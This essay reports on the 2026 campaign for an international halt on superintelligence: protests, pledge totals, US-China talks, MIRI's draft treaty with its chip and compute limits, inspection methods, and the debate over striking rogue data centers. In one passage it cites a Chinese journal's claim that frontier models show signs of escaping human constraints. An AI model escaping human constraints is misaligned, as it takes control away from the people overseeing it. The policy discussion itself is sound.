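When the designer wrote this in early 2026, 711 people had pledged. By the end of May, 1,056 had, about 1 percent of the target, and another 1,896 had asked to be notified about the march. At roughly a hundred new pledges a month, reaching the target would take about 80 years. The organizers hope pledges will come in faster as the total grows, but the total would have to double between six and seven times to reach the target. MIRI was still asking for pledges toward the same threshold in August.

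A public counter can backfire. An official who checks it sees that about a thousand people have promised to come, which makes the concern look more fringe. But the designer called the page a low-effort first step, and MIRI had not yet promoted it heavily, so the count partly reflects how few people have heard of it.

Readers of the designer's post disagreed about the threshold. One proposed starting with 10,000 people in San Francisco and pointed to the Moscow election protests of 2011, where one large rally encouraged a larger one. The designer replied that a march of 10,000 would achieve little and take about as much work as one of 100,000. Another reader objected to the page's statement that "we believe" everyone will die. That reader put the chance below 50 percent but would probably have marched anyway. The designer agreed that a march of this size needs "a bigger tent" and had suggested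 a different slogan to MIRI, "Build an Off Switch".

Signing a statement is much easier than marching. According to the petition *Stand with Nobel Laureates and ex-Military Calling to Ban AI Superintelligence*, more than 800 experts and public figures, including Nobel laureates and former military leaders, have called for a ban on developing superintelligence. In the fall of 2026, online creators with over 300 million combined subscribers led Team Human's *#TeamHuman* statement, which supports "a global slowdown through international agreements". The subscriber count doesn't show how many people signed, but a video could do more than a pledge counter to create common knowledge if millions of people watch it and know that millions of others are watching too.

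### Who marched in 2026

The protests that took place were small. In April, PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a treaty to pause AI development, brought close to 100 people to the Capitol, according to DeSimone's *A future worth fighting for*. Around the same time, dozens of volunteers from 18 states met their representatives to argue for the treaty, which is almost exactly what citizens are asked to do in Chapter 14.

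In July, Stop the AI Race marched from OpenAI's office in San Francisco to Anthropic's headquarters. The group wanted the head of every major laboratory to promise to pause if all the others credibly did the same, a conditional pledge made by companies rather than marchers. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) admired the precision of this demand and would not have gone to a march against AI in general.

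The group returned on September 17, outside a technology conference. The timing looked excellent, because two days earlier *Tuesday Morning Topline* (Barmann, 2026) had noted that Anthropic's chief executive had just endorsed slowing the race. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) put the turnout at about two dozen. That same week, campaigners took Hubinger's estimate to Downing Street and asked for stronger safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *10% Chance of Extinction* (2026). *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026) dismissed the month's protests as staged. Printed T-shirts are not evidence that the protesters' fear was insincere, though the San Francisco rally was too small to be called a mass movement.

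The October 20 walkout was much more widespread. Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders launched in August, organized rallies in 50 US cities and college campuses under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) counted about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office, some with signs reading "Water For People, Not Data Centers". News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported dozens of students at one New York campus. According to NewsRadio 560 WHYN's *Boston-Area College Students To Participate In Nationwide Demonstration On A-I Development* (2026), the announced subjects in Boston were jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety.

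Irreplaceable compares its campaign to the rally for a nuclear freeze that brought a million people to Central Park in June 1982, after which, it claims, Washington and Moscow "stepped back from the brink". The House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution in 1983, and the superpowers agreed in 1987 to eliminate a whole class of missiles. But they never agreed to a freeze, and it is hard to say how much the marchers contributed to the resolution or the missile agreement.

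London had the largest of these crowds, and two marches there show how much the demands differ. On November 21, nearly 1,000 people called for a pause on the most advanced systems and for international regulation (CiudadCCS, *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*). On December 5, hundreds more joined the March Against The Machines (Jordan Mills, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, 2026). The invitation to that march, Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright and environmental damage, but doesn't mention superintelligence. Counting everyone who protested against AI in 2026 as a supporter of a halt would therefore overstate the demand for one.

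The two causes mix even within one crowd. Trazzi, an organizer of Stop the AI Race, quotes an estimate that about half of the participants come from groups that oppose data centers and the like. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, a marcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, but otherwise welcomes AI, has mixed feelings about marching with such groups and calls the worry about water "dumb". Soares has spoken at these protests, which fits the advice against hiding one's views, since Soares can talk about extinction to people who came about something else. The risk is that politicians respond to the easier demands, such as the one about water, which a government could meet in full without slowing any training runs.

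Humans in Control organizes citizens, but it doesn't think grassroots pressure alone can produce a treaty. It expects a treaty to also take diplomats, technical work on verification and political leadership. Its nearer-term goal is for the winner of the 2028 presidential election to take "meaningful executive action" in early 2029. Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't know whether humanity has that long.

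## From first signals to an enforced halt: what governments are asked to do

Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a treaty starts with national leaders saying they would welcome one. They suggest wording for the major powers, beginning "We'd rather not die of machine superintelligence". A leader who says this gives up nothing yet, because the country's laboratories can keep working until rivals agree to stop too.

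A pause by one country alone would gain little time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's governance team, estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but no one else did, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

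A pause by a single company gains even less time. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, though smaller-scale research continues. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the length of the delay. The six weeks may still make Anthropic's next model safer, and other companies may find it easier to pause after seeing a competitor do it.

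### What leaders have said so far

Chapter 14 cites two early signals, both from October 2023. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, acknowledged that superintelligence could be dangerous. Xi Jinping issued a short document on AI governance that called for AI to remain "under human control". Yudkowsky and Soares describe Xi's document as a weak signal. Sunak's signal was also weak, since he said in the same speech that Britain would not rush to regulate.

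Three years later, Washington and Beijing are at least talking. On September 24, 2026, before a summit with Xi, Donald Trump said superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Two days later, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The dialogue's name is misleading because, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" as their term for AI in general.

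In November, Trump spoke both for and against regulating AI. "I don't mind guardrails," he told CBS, as long as they didn't leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026)). On November 19 he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, via Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026)). The same day he told Fox News that he and Xi both backed safety rules. News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) notes that the Chinese account of their meeting contains no specific new rules.

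The most concrete result was an agreement between the two leaders that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This looks like a broader version of Joe Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and it doesn't slow the training of more capable models.

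In Shenzhen, Xi again called for human control of AI, in much the same words as in 2023. The Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, went further that month. Its essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AIs build ever smarter AIs, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay doesn't commit the government to anything, but Chinese officials read Qiushi partly to learn what they may safely say, so it may make it easier for them to voice private worries.

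MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft treaty describes stages that can be used to measure progress so far. In the first stage, the United States and China promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each starts tracking its own AI chips. Next, they open secure channels between senior officials and warn each other before major training runs. Then they negotiate limits and test inspection methods together before signing a binding agreement that other countries can join. The incident channel belongs roughly to the second stage. The announcements from the two summits include no advance notice of training runs and no limits on them.

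### Preparing for a treaty that may never come

The chapter asks elected politicians to raise the danger with colleagues, and some already talk about it openly. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a page of the book's online supplement, collects statements that US politicians of both parties made in the summer of 2025. One called superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now", and another refused to vote for "the development of skynet". Evidently a politician can say such things and stay in office. But none of them calls for a treaty in the quoted passages, and doing so may be riskier.

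The bills in Congress fall far short of a halt. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft treaty on the book's website puts the burden of proof on the developer instead. Under *Article II*, if a developer exceeds the treaty's limits without authorization, the other parties assume that it is trying to build superintelligence. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the first clear proof of danger may be a machine nobody can stop, a court that requires proof may act too late.

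Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a moratorium on building data centers. This would limit the growth of computing power, but existing chips could still be used to train new models. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* argues for getting rid of the chips and the factories that make them as well.

Congress was also considering stricter chip export controls in early December, and the Commerce Department had just issued a rule on advanced chips for data centers in five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. A government that knows where the chips go has part of what it would need to enforce a halt. But the controls are meant to keep China behind, and a halt needs China's agreement more than any other country's except America's.

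The chapter calls on unpersuaded politicians to create an off switch, which could include a register of large chip clusters, inspectors who can tell what a data center is running, and a legal power to suspend a training run. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks superintelligence built under present conditions would probably kill everyone, favors much the same preparations. He isn't convinced that a ban is the only way to survive, but he wants governments to develop the ability to negotiate and enforce a treaty, and to learn enough about AI development to tell whether and when they need one.

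Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a government that waits for the right moment may miss it. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares add that monitoring gets harder as chips spread and algorithms improve. They disagree with Mowshowitz about when to stop, but agree almost entirely about what a legislator should do this year.

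### Eight chips

Under the agreement set out in Chapter 13, coalition countries would gather the GPUs that could train or run more powerful AIs at sites where observers from several treaty members could watch them. Outside those sites, nobody could own more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. Publishing research into more efficient and powerful AI techniques would be illegal.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody knows how to calculate how many chips would be fatal, so they chose a low number. In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, they grant that the rule would hold back a few people's interesting projects. Nine Nvidia H100s, the chip they use as an example, would cost at least $270,000, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists, but it would affect university laboratories and small companies.

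To estimate how much training the limit allows, suppose each H100 runs at 40 percent of its maximum speed, since training rarely keeps chips fully busy. That maximum is about 990 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, or roughly 10^15. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds.

8 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 10^23 FLOP

By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP each, beginning with GPT-4. Eight chips would take a century to perform 10^25 FLOP. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take the same chips 5,000 years.

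Better algorithms shorten these times. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate, more cautious than the book's, that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 10^23 in a little over four years, and the owner of eight chips could get it in one year. A single idea can also bring years of progress at once. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. The halt therefore has to restrict research as well as chips, or governments would have to keep lowering the limit until it reached home computers.

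Clara Collier objects to the limit in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk. Collier writes that more mainstream AI safety organizations see the book's position as a demand for policies that "can't be implemented and would tank the global economy if they were". Collier also argues that so strict a limit follows only from particular beliefs, including that a single AI will improve its own code so fast that the number of chips hardly matters. Someone who expects gradual progress could set a higher limit and tighten it as warnings arrived. Yudkowsky has replied that the book's arguments don't depend on a sudden leap. But the case for a low limit does depend on warnings being unreliable, and a reader who trusts them more has good reason to want a higher limit.

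The draft treaty lets people keep using today's AI systems, including the tools businesses already rely on. The first losses would fall on companies and investors who paid for data centers expecting better models. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets and that the United States would give up its lead.

### How inspectors would check

MIRI's governance team published the draft treaty in November 2025. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version on the book's website, includes a warning that its authors are not policymakers and not well versed in international law. In MIRI's version, developers may train models with up to 10^22 FLOP without telling anyone. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they need approval, and inspectors monitor the run. The treaty bans larger runs, and it also bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to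 train an existing model further. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two 2025 models that were a little behind the leaders, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so training runs of that size would be illegal.

Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to move to a monitored site. This is twice the book's limit, which the annotation to Article II calls "likely still safe for some time yet". To find the chips, governments would combine sales records, intelligence, data on electricity use and whistleblower tips. At first, inspectors would need physical access to the chips to check whether a company was training a new model or only running an old one. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each monitored run, and members could demand inspections of suspicious sites at short notice.

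Large data centers are easy to find. According to the supplement, one H100 uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city. Even a bunker with diesel generators would need about one tank truck of fuel a day for every 10,000 chips. But the forbidden runs require far fewer chips. The table uses the same 40 percent assumption as before and the supplement's price of $30,000 a chip.

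| H100s running for a year | Training possible | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (the book's limit) | 10^23 FLOP | $240,000 |
| 16 (the draft's limit) | 2 × 10^23 FLOP | $480,000 |
| 80 | 10^24 FLOP | $2.4 million |
| 800 | 10^25 FLOP | $24 million |
| 40,000 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | $1.2 billion |

Eighty chips, using about as much electricity as 80 homes, could reach the draft's upper limit in a year. Satellites would not pick them out, so inspectors would have to rely on informants and sales records, including records of chips bought years before any treaty. New chips are easier to track because nearly all of them depend on a few firms, such as the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that makes TSMC's most advanced machines.

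Research is harder to police than chips because inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips. The draft would forbid or supervise work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, but would allow narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted work, few enough for governments to keep in touch with them and interview them. Under Article IX, each country would set up a secure way for researchers to report forbidden discoveries they make by accident.

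Scher and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Inspections could expose commercial and military secrets, and a government could abuse its power to track researchers. They think an uncontrolled race carries a greater risk of tyranny, since whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence would have unrivaled power. Because the draft lets countries keep their chips, a country that openly broke the agreement could quickly start a large training run. The draft also works mainly by limiting training. If a company has already trained a model that can cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research, governments would also have to control how people run it, which would require more intrusive inspections. The unreleased models that worried employees at Anthropic and OpenAI in November 2026 may already raise this problem.

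### When a nuclear power says no

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a stand-off in which the United States, Britain, China and Russia all take the danger seriously, but another nuclear power thinks the danger is nonsense and starts building a data center to develop more capable AI. They say the four should first tell the other country that the project frightens them and ask it not to build. The four should offer it membership in the treaty on equal terms, with the same monitoring they accept for themselves. If the country refuses, they should warn that they will destroy the data center by cyberattack, sabotage or conventional airstrike. They should carry out the attack even if the country threatens to answer with nuclear weapons, because Yudkowsky and Soares think the data center could kill more people than those weapons would.

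In his Spectator review *The end is nigh*, Ball (2025) thinks this policy would have "a huge chance of starting a global thermonuclear war". He doubts that the great powers would trust one another to keep their commitments, or that China would accept an American attack on North Korea over AI research.

The draft treaty deals with part of the trust problem, because American and Chinese inspectors would see the same evidence. It permits force only in an emergency or after other measures have failed, and it requires the attacker to explain itself publicly and stop once the forbidden work has stopped. It offers less protection if the United States or China cheats, because the two countries would run the treaty's council by unanimous consent and each could presumably block a ruling against itself.

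The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues mainly that the stand-off is unlikely to reach war, because even a leader who disagreed about AI "probably wouldn't want to try their luck" against such a coalition. It also relies on clear warnings to prevent a war by misjudgment. There is some precedent for a nuclear power absorbing a conventional attack without using its nuclear weapons. In May 2025 India fired missiles at air bases in Pakistan, Pakistan struck back, and the two agreed to a ceasefire within days. But each side could claim success and stop, whereas the builder of a forbidden data center would have to give up the project for good.

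Whether a strike would be worth the risk depends on how likely the data center is to produce a superintelligence, as well as on how deadly superintelligence is. If an attack has a one-in-five chance of starting a nuclear war that kills half of humanity, its expected toll is 10 percent of humanity. If superintelligence is 95 percent likely to kill everyone, leaving the data center alone would kill more people on average only if it has at least a 10.5 percent chance of producing one. Someone who thinks superintelligence is 5 percent likely to kill everyone would not strike on these numbers even if the data center were certain to succeed. Extinction would also prevent all future generations, which strengthens the case for a strike, and letting one country build might encourage others. Still, Ball's worry is reasonable even for a reader who accepts the book's thesis, because the coalition would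 have to guess how close the builder was.

### Thirteen years to start drafting

After 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed on November 21, 2026, to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

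MIRI's plan would avoid some of that delay by starting with two countries instead of a forum where any government can hold up the rest. The United States and China could also move faster if something frightened them both. But autonomous weapons are in some ways an easier subject, since a government can ban them without giving up its most valuable industry or letting foreign inspectors into its data centers.

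A halt negotiated at the Geneva pace would probably arrive too late for a limit on chips to work. If the computing needed for a given capability kept falling by two-thirds every year for 13 years, it would fall by a factor of about 1.6 million, and a single H100 could match the result of a 10^25 FLOP training run in under five hours.
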